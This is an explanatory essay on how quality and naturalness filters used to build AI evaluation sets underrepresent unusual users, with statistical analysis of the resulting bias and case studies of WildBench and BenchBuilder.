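# How naturalness and quality filters push evaluation sets away from unusual users

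## Evaluation sets, filters and unusual users

An evaluation set is a fixed collection of requests that developers and outside researchers use to test an AI model, scoring how it handles each one. People usually call the set a benchmark when its makers publish it with a scoring rule so that others can run it on their own models. The score serves as an estimate of how the model will behave with the public, which nobody can observe in advance.

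People who build evaluation sets usually collect or generate far more candidate requests than they keep. They discard those that look garbled, peculiar or unlike anything a real person would send. A filter is any rule, human judgement or model score that decides whether a candidate enters the set. Filtering makes a set cleaner, but it may also make it less representative of the public, since some real people write garbled or peculiar requests. A model that serves everyone else well may serve those people badly.

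### From candidate requests to a score

Candidate items for evaluation sets come from several sources. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 43.3% had items their authors wrote by hand, 42.6% reused data from older benchmarks, and 31.2% had items generated by a language model. Many benchmarks combined these sources.

Test questions can also come from real users. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) test how models handle news and politics, using a mix of questions from forums and social media, expert-written questions and synthetic ones. They say a test set should reproduce the unclear and badly phrased questions that people really ask, but that this is in tension with the need to probe known weaknesses often enough to give statistically meaningful results. They warn that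 a set made only of polished expert questions will miss important failures.

Evaluation sets built from real use show most clearly how much filtering discards. *RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) started from the logs of OpenClaw, a program through which a language model edits files and runs commands for its user. The logs held 450,766 calls, grouped into 110,170 sessions, and the model had tools to use in 76,155 of them. Removing automated messages left 40,713 sessions. The researchers then set rules on length, required a recognisable intent, and removed duplicates, sessions with passwords or other secrets, and sessions that held only a greeting. That left 6,995 sessions, and a program could check the outcome of 5,260. The researchers turned 414 of these into candidate tasks, read them by hand, and dropped those that were ambiguous or unreproducible. The published set has 281 tasks,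 about one for every 270 tool-using sessions.

Builders who generate their candidate items also filter them, and the filter can affect what they generate later. In *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark for text-to-image models, one model writes prompts and another reviews them. Rejected prompts go back to the first model with the reasons for rejection, so later batches should contain fewer prompts of that kind. In *MoveBench* (2026), which covers sports and health coaching, a model rejects every item it flags as moderate or high risk. Human experts review only the remaining items, so under this design they never see the rejected ones.

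Builders then choose the final items, seldom at random. Bean and colleagues found that 46.2% of benchmarks picked at least some items by stated rules, while 17.1% used any random sampling and 7.0% used only random sampling.

Evaluators usually collect a model's response to every request, mark each response, and compare models by their average marks. If they count wrong responses, the average is a failure rate, the share of requests with a response marked wrong. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, point out that an equal-weighted average fits the assumption that the requests are a random sample of some real use. This assumption generally does not hold. When the researchers changed the weights on the items of established benchmarks, performance changed by up to 10% and some models moved up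 to five places in a ranking of 14.

### Distribution shift

A model's deployment distribution is the set of requests it receives in real use, with their real frequencies. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. For example, distribution shift occurs when a company tests a speech recogniser in quiet offices and then sells it to taxi drivers.

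A filter changes the mix of requests in an evaluation set only if the acceptance probability, the chance that a given request passes the filter, differs between kinds of request. If a builder discarded nine in ten requests at random, the remaining tenth would have the same mix as the whole, apart from sampling error. But if clear requests pass half the time and garbled ones pass one time in fifty, garbled requests will be 25 times rarer, relative to clear ones, in the evaluation set than in use. If the model also fails more often on garbled requests, the measured failure rate will be too low.

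Repeating the test will not expose the problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations go wrong, makes the general point that a benchmark can keep producing the same score while systematically under-covering what it is supposed to measure.

### Coherence, typicality and plausibility

Builders describe their criteria with words such as quality, clarity, naturalness and realism. Most of these refer to one of three checks. A coherence filter checks whether a reader can tell what the person wants, and removes requests that look unclear, rambling, contradictory or incomplete. A typicality filter removes requests that are unlike most others or that too few people make. A plausibility rating is a score, from a human or a model, for how likely a real user would be to send the request.

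In *Generating event descriptions under syntactic and semantic constraints*, Cao, Holt and colleagues (2024) measured the naturalness and typicality of sentences in separate experiments. "The runner ran the it" is malformed, though a reader can guess at the event. "The table ran the marathon" is grammatical but describes something that doesn't happen. The researchers object to malformed sentences because different annotators will repair the same sentence in different ways, which adds noise to the measurements. They accept that atypical content may not matter for some purposes.

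An event can also be plausible without being typical. *Modeling Semantic Plausibility by Injecting World Knowledge* (2018) gives the example of a man swallowing a candy, a paintball or a desk. The first two are plausible, but only the candy is typical. *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement* (2024) likewise defines plausibility as a matter of degree, and under its definition an unusual event may still be highly plausible.

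Written records are a poor guide to what is plausible, because people don't bother to state the obvious. According to *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), texts mention a person dying more readily than a person breathing. Texts therefore leave out many plausible events, though every event they do record is plausible. The same holds for requests. Any message a person really sent is plausible by definition, even if a judge gives it a low score, and users may later send messages that are not yet in the logs.

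Automating the judgement adds another difficulty, because a filter may fail to distinguish impossible sentences from merely unlikely ones. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that language models assign to the two kinds of sentence. It used base models, which have not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In the hardest comparison, the impossible sentence ended in a word related to its topic (a car gets a parking ticket from "the brake") and the possible one ended in an unrelated word ("the explorer"). Every model performed at chance or worse. This result applies directly to filters that use raw probabilities, but it is weaker evidence about assistant models asked outright for a rating.

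Builders often combine these criteria. *DICE-BENCH* (2025), a test of tool use in group conversations, used a model to rate each generated dialogue on qualities including coherence and human-likeness, and the authors later judged real-world applicability themselves. When filters are applied in stages like this, a request that meets two criteria can still be rejected on a third.

### Three senses of "unusual"

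A request is unusual if its content is rare, its form is odd, or both. Content is rare when few people ask about the subject. Form is odd when the spelling, length or order differs from what a builder expects, or when expected context is missing. An unusual user is a person whose language, beliefs, condition or aims differ from those that evaluation designers expect.

Unusual users sometimes send ordinary requests. Someone in the middle of a psychotic episode may ask when the pharmacy closes, and no filter will remove the message. A conventional accountant may ask something that nobody has ever asked before. Most filters act on messages, so they remove unusual users only to the extent that the difference shows in the writing. A few filters act on people directly. *BehaviorBench* (2026), which tests predictions of users' decisions from public wallet records, has a step named "Normal users"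 that keeps wallets with between 50 and 10,000 records and activity in at least five markets, along with some other limits. The paper cautions that the excluded wallets are not necessarily invalid users.

Writers on disability have thought about atypical people the longest. *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018) warned that developers often disregard outlier data as noise, and that disabled people are not one cohesive group and include many outliers. OCAD University's *Trust Meter Technical Specification* (2026) defines an outlier as someone whose data lies outside, or at the edge of, the examples a model learns from. Accessibility Standards Canada's national standard, *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), calls the resulting harm "statistical discrimination" and says that proportional representation in the data does not fix it. The standard also requires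 organisations to report performance separately for people with disabilities.

These documents deal mainly with training data and automated decisions, so applying them to evaluation sets is an inference, though it seems a fair one. An unusual user can be disadvantaged twice, because the model had few similar examples to learn from and the testers had few to test on. The remark about proportional representation also applies. If a condition affects one user in ten thousand, and those users write as often as anyone else, a proportional set of 1,000 requests will contain on average 0.1 requests from them. They can therefore be missing from the set even if no filter removed them.

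### Three example messages

Three invented messages show how differently the same filters can treat different people.

Two hours into a conversation, a user who believes that a television newsreader is addressing them personally, and has explained this at length, writes: "He wore the blue tie again like I told you, so do I answer tonight or wait til the sign off." This message fails a coherence filter when judged alone because no reader can tell who "he" is, but the earlier conversation makes the question clear and alarming. Whether the message passes therefore depends on how much of the conversation the evaluation's builder keeps. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable dynamics in AI, draws on real conversations but takes only the opening message of each, so a late message like this one is never a candidate.

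In the tablets message, someone using a second language writes, "Forgeted tablet morning, now take two?" The writer wants to know whether to double up after a missed dose, which is one of the most common questions in medicine. A typicality filter that sorts by subject would keep the message. Anyone who has worked behind a pharmacy counter would find it plausible, but a coherence filter might well reject it because it names no drug and has spelling and grammar mistakes.

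The wardrobe message is well formed: "Please write the minutes of the annual general meeting of the moths in my late aunt's wardrobe, in the style of a parish council, with apologies for absence. I want to read it at her funeral." The request is sincere and coherent, but very few others resemble it, so a typicality filter is the one most likely to remove it. A rater might also mistake it for a joke or for something a researcher made up.

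### Why designers filter

Logs contain a lot of text that nobody meant as a request. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) uses prompts that people typed into a public contest between image-generating models, and it discards chat snippets, debug strings and empty prompts, along with unsafe content and personal information. Other prompts are real requests but can't be scored reliably. *KnowVis* rejects prompts that are overly complex or that no one could verify by looking at the picture, and Lv and colleagues dropped tasks that call for aesthetic judgement. Keeping an ambiguous item distorts the scores, because a model that happens to guess the marker's reading gains points over one that made an equally reasonable guess.

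Testing also costs money, and near-duplicate items add little information. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) removes items whose text closely resembles another item's, and items that rank models in much the same order as another item.

Protecting privacy, like favoring typical cases, tends to exclude unusual users, because rare details identify people. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's system for studying how people use its Claude models, groups similar conversations and requires a minimum number of distinct users in each group. *CanaryBench* (2026) reports that a similar rule, publishing only groups of at least 25 conversations, cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32. These rules apply to summaries of usage rather than evaluation sets, but designers who rely on the summaries will not learn of the small groups. Accessibility Standards Canada notes that data about disability is highly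 distinctive and so makes people easy to identify. A rule that protects disabled people's privacy can therefore also keep their conversations out of the summaries designers see.

### The claim and its rival

The claim to test is that filters remove the users on whom models fail most. For this to be true, filters must remove unusual users' requests at a higher rate than other people's, and models must fail more often on the removed requests. If a model answers the tablets message as safely as it would answer a tidy version, removing that message does not inflate the score.

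The argument for filters is that they mostly remove bad items, which make an evaluation worse. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) defends strict filtering on the principle that losing some valid items is better than keeping flawed ones. To check the paper's own AI filter, reviewers examined 240 machine-written questions, half of which it had rejected. Of the 120 rejected questions, 61 were flawed and 59 were sound. Of the 120 that passed, 12 were flawed. The filter therefore caught most of the flawed questions but rejected nearly as many sound ones. None of these questions came from users, so the figures show how many sound questions such a filter can reject, but not which users it would exclude.

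The best support for the rival view comes from Lv and colleagues, who measured how far their cuts had moved the set away from the 76,155 logged sessions. Their measure was Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The final 281 tasks differed from the logs by 0.029 on type of task, 0.023 on number of user turns, 0.045 on tools available and 0.023 on tool calls. These differences are small for such a severe selection. In a separate comparison, on categories devised for OpenClaw, the finished set was 0.146 from the logs, while SWE-bench, a well-known set of software problems, was at 0.615 and the web-browsing set WebArena was at 1. The source of a set can evidently matter much more than how heavily its builders filter it.

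None of those measures records wording, though, so a misspelled request and its tidy rewrite count as the same task. Nor do they record what sort of person was writing. All the users were employees of one organisation, and the researchers rewrote every request into a standalone instruction before adding it to the set.

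## How a filter changes a measured failure rate

A filter changes a measured failure rate by changing how much each kind of request counts toward the average. The size and direction of the change depend on how the filter's decisions correlate with the model's failures, and a short formula gives both.

### The covariance identity

Let x be a request from the deployment distribution. Write a(x) for its acceptance probability and f(x) for the probability that the model fails on it. The true failure rate is the average of f over all requests, E[f]. The filtered set has a different average, because a request with an acceptance probability of 0.8 is four times as likely to enter the set as one with 0.2. Each request therefore counts in proportion to a(x):

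measured rate = E[a × f] / E[a]

Subtracting the true rate gives the error:

measured rate − true rate = (E[a × f] − E[a] × E[f]) / E[a] = Cov(a, f) / E[a]

Cov(a, f) is the covariance of acceptance and failure. It is positive when the filter is more likely to accept requests on which the model tends to fail, negative when it is more likely to reject them, and zero when acceptance and failure are uncorrelated. E[a] is the share of candidates that pass.

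A filter unrelated to failure therefore doesn't change the average failure rate, however many requests it discards. Halving every acceptance probability leaves the error the same, because it halves both the covariance and the mean acceptance probability. A filter that tends to reject failure-prone requests makes the error negative, so the measured failure rate is lower than the true one.

A difficulty filter, which removes items that models find easy, has the opposite effect. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 2,500 expert-written academic questions whose organisers rejected any submission that leading models could answer. They logged over 70,000 attempts, and the models failed about 13,000 questions, which went on to human reviewers. GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the finished set correctly. The paper acknowledges that low scores are partly by design, so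 this result doesn't measure how often models fail on academic questions in general.

The error can also differ between models, since each has its own f. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 different "adversary" models to identify and filter out easy items, and found that stronger adversaries produced harder sets. They also tested two datasets whose human writers had tried to fool a particular model. Scores fell broadly, but disproportionately for the targeted model.

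When comparing two models, the error in the measured gap is the covariance of a with the difference between their failure probabilities, again divided by E[a]. If both models fail on the same requests equally often, the errors in their scores cancel and the measured gap is correct. A filter can therefore be harmless for ranking models but still give the wrong failure rate for each one.

### A worked example

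Suppose 5% of the requests a model receives are unusual. Model A fails on 2% of ordinary requests and 20% of unusual ones, so its true failure rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%. A filter keeps 80% of ordinary requests and 20% of unusual ones.

Out of 10,000 requests, the filter keeps 7,600 of the 9,500 ordinary ones and 100 of the 500 unusual ones. The share of unusual requests falls from 5% to 1.3%. Model A fails on 152 of the ordinary requests that remain and 20 of the unusual ones, so its measured failure rate is 2.2% (172 of 7,700).

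The identity gives the same answer. With two groups, the covariance is the product of the groups' shares, the difference in their acceptance rates and the difference in their failure rates: 0.05 × 0.95 × (−0.6) × 0.18 = −0.00513. Dividing by the overall acceptance rate of 0.77 gives an error of −0.0067, or about −0.7 percentage points.

Now take Model B, which fails on 2.2% of ordinary requests and 5% of unusual ones.

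| | Failure on ordinary requests | Failure on unusual requests | True failure rate | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 20% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| Model B | 2.2% | 5% | 2.3% | 2.2% |

Model A fails about a quarter more often than the other model overall, and four times as often for people who send unusual requests, but a company comparing the two on the filtered set would see a tie. These numbers are invented. A later section covers the evidence on how much worse real models do on unusual requests.

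If the company scored the unusual requests separately, it might still miss the difference, because a filtered set of 1,000 items would contain only about 13 of them. Model A would fail on 2.6 of the 13 on average, but it would pass them all about 5% of the time. Model B would pass them all about half the time. If a model has no failures in 13 items, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/13), or about 21%, so even a perfect result is compatible with Model A's 20%. The 13 items would also have to cover every kind of unusual request, from misspelled questions about tablets to minutes for moths.

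With no failures among 13 items, the usual textbook interval, which relies on the central limit theorem, has zero width and wrongly implies that the model never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small sets, which still have some width when there are no failures. An unfiltered random sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 unusual requests, and no failures among those 50 would put the upper bound on their failure rate near 6%. Sampling extra requests from this rare group would narrow the interval further.

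### Meng's identity for biased samples

Survey statisticians have the same problem, because people decide for themselves whether to answer a survey. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) starts from a covariance formula that dates back to 1950s work on ratio estimators. Let R equal 1 for each member of the population who is in the sample and 0 for everyone else, and let G be the quantity of interest. The sample average of G minus its population average is Cov(R, G) / E[R]. This has the same form as the filter identity, with actual inclusion in place of the probability of inclusion. Meng's formula is exact for one finished sample, while the filter identity, which uses a(x), describes a filter's effect over a very large number of requests.

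Meng then rewrites the error as a product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((1 − s) / s) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between inclusion and the quantity of interest, s is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity. Meng calls them measures of data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any sample, random or not, as the review *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) restates. Random sampling helps because it keeps ρ very close to zero in a large population.

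Even a small correlation between whether people are included in a sample and how they answer can make a large sample much less accurate. Meng studied self-reported support for Donald Trump before the 2016 US presidential election and estimated this correlation, ρ, at about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, are only as accurate as a simple random sample of about 400.

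The same calculation works for the filter in the example, where the correlation between passing the filter and a failure by Model A is about −0.07. If a tester ran the filter over a log of ten million requests and scored everything that passed, the measured failure rate would be about as accurate as one from a random sample of 630 unfiltered requests, even though many researchers would regard a correlation that small as negligible.

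Enlarging the filtered set doesn't remove the error, and the narrower confidence interval makes it harder to notice. With 1,000 filtered items, the usual 95% interval for Model A would run from about 1.3% to 3.1%, which includes the true rate of 2.9%. With 100,000 items, it would run from about 2.1% to 2.3%, well below the true rate. Meng named this problem the Big Data Paradox.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, reproduced the effect with AI data. They used PRISM, a dataset in which people rated the responses language models gave them, and sampled it so that responses the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others. When they sampled 5% of the data, the correlation between selection and rating had a magnitude of only 0.029. As the samples grew, the bias persisted and the 95% intervals contained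 the true average far less than 95% of the time. Prediction-powered inference, a popular method that combines a few human labels with many machine predictions, didn't remove the bias, because it corrects the predictions using the same biased labels.

The sample alone is also not enough to estimate ρ. As Meng points out, every member of the sample has R = 1, so there is nothing to correlate. To work out how far the filter moved the failure rate, a builder needs some of the rejected items or an outside measurement of the true rate.

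Meng's identity assumes that the recorded values are correct. *Big data, big problems* (2021), which defends a large COVID-19 survey against criticism based on Meng's framework, stresses that the identity no longer applies when answers contain measurement error. In an AI evaluation, measurement error means bad marking, and marking is hardest when the user's intent is unclear. A coherence filter may therefore bias the selection of items while making the marks more accurate.

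In the example, suppose markers wrongly fail some of the sound answers to unusual requests but make no other mistakes. For Model A, the unfiltered set gives a failure rate closer to the true one than the filtered set does until markers wrongly fail about 13% of those sound answers. For Model B, which handles unusual requests fairly well, that threshold is below 2%. Filtering is therefore easiest to defend when marking is unreliable and the model is not much worse on the requests that the filter removes. A builder can check the marking by having several people mark the same answers, but has to test the model on the removed requests to find out how well it handles them.

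### Several filters in a row

Candidate requests usually pass through several filters. Suppose there are four, each keeping 90% of ordinary requests and 60% of unusual ones. Few builders would worry about any one of them. If the pass rates multiply, about 66% of ordinary requests and 13% of unusual ones survive all four. Unusual requests' share of the set falls from 5% to 3.4% after one filter, then to 2.3%, 1.5% and finally 1.0%.

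Pass rates multiply only if, within each group, passing one filter doesn't affect the chance of passing the next. Real filters probably overlap, since a rambling message may fail a coherence filter and also get a low plausibility rating. If all four filters rejected exactly the same requests, the last three would do nothing and the share would stay at 3.4%. But filters can also reject different people, as with the tablets message and the minutes for the moths. If each filter rejected a different 40% of unusual requests, with as little overlap as possible, three of the four would be enough to reject them all.

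To find out which case applies, a builder has to record which requests each filter rejects. The final failure rate is a poor guide, because Model A's measured rate with four multiplying filters is 2.2%, almost the same as with the single filter in the worked example. Once unusual requests make up only 1% of the set, removing them all can lower the rate by at most another 0.2 percentage points.

### Reweighting existing benchmarks

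Ailem and colleagues (2024) tested how sensitive benchmark results are to the mix of items by giving some prompts more weight than others. A weight plays the same role in the identity as an acceptance probability. They used four benchmarks and found that scores moved by up to 10%. HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense, ANLI tests whether one statement follows from another, and CNN/Daily Mail tests news summarization.

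The researchers drew 100,000 random sets of weights for each benchmark. The 10% shifts occurred on the first three benchmarks, while scores on CNN/Daily Mail moved by at most 3%. On ANLI, the top two models changed places in about half of the weightings, which suggests that they were close to tied. On CNN/Daily Mail, almost no pair of models ever changed places. Within each benchmark, scores moved by similar amounts for every model, so the sensitivity seems to depend more on the benchmark than on the model.

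These experiments show that scores depend on the mix of prompts, but they don't estimate the effect of a filter. Random weights have no systematic link to failure, so the shifts in score come from chance covariance between weight and failure, which would shrink if the benchmark had more prompts. If a filter tends to reject failure-prone requests, the covariance it produces would not shrink as prompts were added.

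*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) later used more realistic mixes. It pooled items from 54 benchmarks, labelled them by subject and skill, and built 1,000-item tests in four ways: at random, balanced by subject, and with the subject mixes of two well-known evaluations, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. A typical model's accuracy varied across the four mixes by 3.39 percentage points in English and 4.95 in Korean. For 29.5% of model pairs, the model that scored higher on science scored lower on art and sports.

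Rankings don't always change, though. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) compared 15 models on MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, under three different weightings. Doubling the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects lowered the leading model's score from 0.797 to 0.776, but the ranking stayed the same. The leader was about 10 percentage points ahead of the runner-up under all three weightings.

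Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prove a result that helps explain the difference. They place every item on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and measure how far items would have to move, on average, to turn the benchmark's spread of difficulty into the spread that the evaluator cares about. If the gap between two models changes only gradually with difficulty, the error in the measured gap is at most this distance multiplied by the steepest rate of change. The benchmark therefore can't reverse the ranking of two models whose true gap is larger than this limit. The guarantee doesn't cover models with a smaller gap, or models that differ sharply on a narrow class of requests.

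Sun and colleagues also measured 25 benchmarks and found that 10 were at least 0.10 away from an even spread of difficulty. They chose an even spread as a neutral default for when the right spread is unknown, so the figure doesn't show how far those benchmarks are from real use. Reweighting of any kind can only move weight among items that a builder has already accepted.

### Requests that a filter never accepts

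If a builder knows every acceptance probability and none is zero, reweighting can correct for the filter. Horvitz–Thompson weighting, named after a 1952 paper, weights each item by one divided by its acceptance probability. In the worked example, ordinary requests get a weight of 1.25 and unusual ones a weight of 5. This restores unusual requests to their 5% share and returns Model A's estimated failure rate to 2.9% on average.

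The correction is fragile. In a 1,000-item set, each failure on an unusual request moves the corrected estimate by nearly 0.4 of a percentage point, so chance has a large effect. Builders also rarely know how likely the filter was to keep each item. Meng warns that this kind of estimate is extremely sensitive to errors in those probabilities, because an item with a very small estimated probability gets an enormous weight. If the builder in the example believed that the filter kept 40% of unusual requests when it really kept 20%, the corrected rate would be about 2.5%.

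Weighting each item by one divided by its acceptance probability fails when that probability is zero, because there is no item to weight. The question about the newsreader's blue tie has an acceptance probability of zero in any benchmark that takes only opening messages. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) offers a way to weight scores to match deployment, but the method requires every kind of request found in deployment to have some chance of appearing in the evaluated data.

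Suppose the filter rejects every unusual request and Model A's measured failure rate is 2%. One option is to report this figure as the rate on ordinary requests only. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) discusses the equivalent step in causal inference, where researchers restrict a study to the part of the population that their data cover. The restriction is valid, but it changes the question being studied. Anyone who applies the result to the whole population is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the missing people are like the rest.

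The alternative is to assume nothing about the missing group's failure rate and calculate the range of possible overall rates. Ordinary requests contribute 0.95 × 2% = 1.9% to the overall failure rate. Unusual requests contribute nothing if the model never fails on them and 5% if it always does. The true rate therefore lies between 1.9% and 6.9%. The width of this range equals the share of requests that are missing. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) credits this general result to the economist Charles Manski's 1989 work. Testing more ordinary requests would make the 1.9% more precise but leave the width at five points.

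According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran tried bounds like these on surveys with missing data in 1953 and gave up because they were often too conservative. They wouldn't help the company choose between Model A and Model B, since Model B's range would be 2.1% to 7.1%, which overlaps most of Model A's. Further assumptions narrow the bounds. If Model A fails on unusual requests at least as often as on ordinary ones, but no more than 30% of the time, its overall failure rate is between 2.0% and 3.4%. Evidence for these limits and for the 5% share has to come from outside the filtered set.

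The bounds are tighter when the missing group is smaller. If the filter had excluded only one request in a thousand, the range would be 0.1 percentage points wide, and most people would reasonably ignore it when quoting the overall rate. But the failure rate for the excluded users could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Model A's measured rate would stay at 2% whether an update doubled its failures on their requests or eliminated them. Sun and colleagues similarly prove that if a benchmark has no items in some range of difficulty, an improvement confined to that range can be undetectable however many times testers repeat the evaluation.

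## Filters applied to prompts from real chat logs

Two research groups have built evaluation sets from real chat logs and described their filters in enough detail to trace a single message through them. One built WildBench from WildChat, a public collection of anonymised ChatGPT conversations. The other built BenchBuilder, a program that selects test prompts from the logs of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

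### WildBench

In *WildBench*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) reduced more than a million WildChat conversations to 1,024 tasks. They removed queries shorter than 10 tokens (seven or eight English words) or longer than 3,000. They also removed conversations with more than five turns, because longer ones tend to cover several topics. They excluded toxic conversations because they wanted to test ability rather than content moderation.

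They kept only English prompts, and this rule may have removed more prompts than any other. In the later WildChat release that *EUDAIMONIA* draws on, 1.4 million of the 3.2 million queries are in English, so the same rule would discard more than half.

To find near-duplicates, the researchers turned each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They discarded queries whose similarity to another query was above 0.9. They then kept only the last conversation from each device.

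GPT-4-Turbo and two Claude 3 models next rated the difficulty of each remaining task on a five-point scale. The researchers dropped every task that all three models rated "easy" or "very easy" and drew 1,500 of the others at random. GPT-4-Turbo summarised what the user wanted in each one, and human reviewers used the summaries to remove "nonsensical" tasks. The reviewers also checked that the tasks were challenging and varied. This stage left 1,024 tasks, removing nearly a third of the 1,500, all of which had passed every automatic rule.

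Lin and colleagues say the result has a natural distribution of tasks, because its mix of task categories resembles WildChat's. But a random draw only reproduces the mix that remained after the earlier rules were applied. The 12 categories, like RealClawBench's, are also too broad to show who was asking or how they wrote.

Unlike filters that work against unusual requests, removing near-duplicates increases their share of the set, because it thins out popular questions and leaves unique ones alone.

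### BenchBuilder

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) selected 500 prompts from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts to make Arena-Hard-Auto. They first removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations, and non-English prompts. Clustering software sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics.

GPT-4-Turbo then gave each prompt a score from 0 to 7, with one point for each of these qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. It was instructed to assess how well the prompt would test an advanced assistant, which is different from whether a real person would send it. To earn the specificity point, a prompt had to request a well-defined output "without leaving any ambiguity", so the score includes a coherence filter.

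The researchers discarded prompts that scored below 6 and topics with an average score below 5. They then picked 250 of the remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each. An earlier account, *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* by LMSYS, the group that started Chatbot Arena, gives the cut-off for topics as 6.

A prompt needs at least six of the seven qualities to pass. When GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 75,000 Arena prompts, the average prompt had about 3.4 qualities, 17.9% reached 6 and only 0.2% had all seven. Creative writing seldom calls for technical accuracy or systematic problem-solving, and a prompt that lacks both can score no higher than 5. Li, Chiang and colleagues say that the finished set consists mostly of "well-defined, technical problem-solving queries" and acknowledge that their seven qualities may favour technical fields. Lin and colleagues count more than 57%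 of its tasks as coding and debugging.

Under the rule about topics, a prompt's acceptance also depends on what other people wrote. One low-scoring topic was "Flirty Texting Strategies". If the software assigns someone's detailed and difficult question about a relationship to that topic, the rule excludes the question along with the rest of the topic, however well it scores.

### The three example messages

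The message about the newsreader's blue tie comes two hours into a conversation. WildBench's five-turn limit almost certainly removes it, and so does BenchBuilder's rule against multi-turn conversations, in both cases before the message is checked for sense. If the same person opened a new conversation with those words, the message would be long enough for WildBench, but the reviewers might well call it nonsensical, and BenchBuilder would probably give it very few points.

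The prompt "Forgeted tablet morning, now take two?" is nine or ten tokens long, depending on how a model splits the misspelled word, which puts it at WildBench's lower limit. If it passed, all three models would probably rate it easy, and the difficulty rule would remove it. In BenchBuilder it might earn points for domain knowledge, technical accuracy and real-world application. One of Li, Chiang and colleagues' examples, a question asking who was US president in 1975, scored 4.

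The tablets message would still be removed if a fluent speaker had written it as "I forgot to take my tablet this morning, should I take two now?" That version would pass the length limit but fail on difficulty in WildBench and on score in BenchBuilder. In this case the filters mostly remove a type of question, regardless of who asks it, except that the length rule penalises people who leave words out.

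The request for minutes of the moths' annual general meeting has the best chance of the three. It meets all of WildBench's basic rules and has no near-duplicates. It would drop out if all three models rated it easy or if the reviewers took it for nonsense, though a summary of the user's intent would probably mention the funeral, which would help it. BenchBuilder is stricter. *Introducing Hard Prompts* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) lists a comparable request, for the opening of a story about a man with an iPhone who travels back to the 1930s, which had three of the seven qualities. The moth request might gain two more, for complexity and for knowledge of parish procedure, but its total of five would still be one below the threshold.

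### Rules that count people

WildBench's rule of one conversation per device spreads the set over more users. Suppose a log holds 900 conversations from one enthusiast and one each from 100 other people. The enthusiast accounts for 90% of the log but only about 1% of what remains after the rule is applied. Lin and colleagues introduced the rule because tasks from one user may require similar skills. It also helps unusual users, since someone who writes only once counts as much as a heavy user.

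However, the rule means that an average over the set describes people's last conversations rather than all the requests a model receives. If a model fails mainly with people who talk to it for hours every day, the set underrepresents those failures. The rule also counts people who share a computer, such as in a library, as one user.

*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019), an older dataset of Google searches with answers from Wikipedia, had a rule with the opposite effect. It included a query only if several users had sent it within a short period, which selects directly for typical queries. Privacy was probably the reason, since the researchers describe the queries as anonymised and aggregated.

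A simple model shows how strongly such a rule favours common questions. Suppose that other people send the same question λ times on average during the period, independently of one another. The chance that someone else sends it at least once is 1 − e^(−λ), so a question has a 95% chance of passing when λ is 3 and a 1% chance when λ is 0.01. For rare questions the chance is almost equal to λ, so a question ten times rarer is about ten times less likely to pass. If the rule compares exact wording, which would be easiest, the misspelling "forgeted" counts against the tablets message even though thousands of people ask the same thing with better spelling.

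Kwiatkowski and colleagues also required at least eight words, certain grammatical patterns and a Wikipedia page among the top five search results. Each of the three example messages would have failed at least one filter. But the researchers treated unclear questions more generously than later dataset builders have. Annotators marked a question as bad if it was ambiguous, incomprehensible or dependent on a false premise, but these questions stayed in the dataset as items with no answer.

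### How much of the traffic is uninformative

Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 comparisons between models from May to December 2024. About 2.1% of the prompts, some 7,500, were a version of "hi" in some language. Many other repeats came from visitors who sent the same prompt again to see two more models answer it. Some were well-known puzzles that people use to try out new models, such as counting the r's in "strawberry". After Arena removed repeats by the same user on the same day, the share of unique prompts rose from 65% to 80%.

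Li, Chiang and Dunlap capped each of the thousand or so most common prompts at 25 appearances, which removed 8.6% of the votes. The cap keeps greetings in the data but stops them from dominating it.

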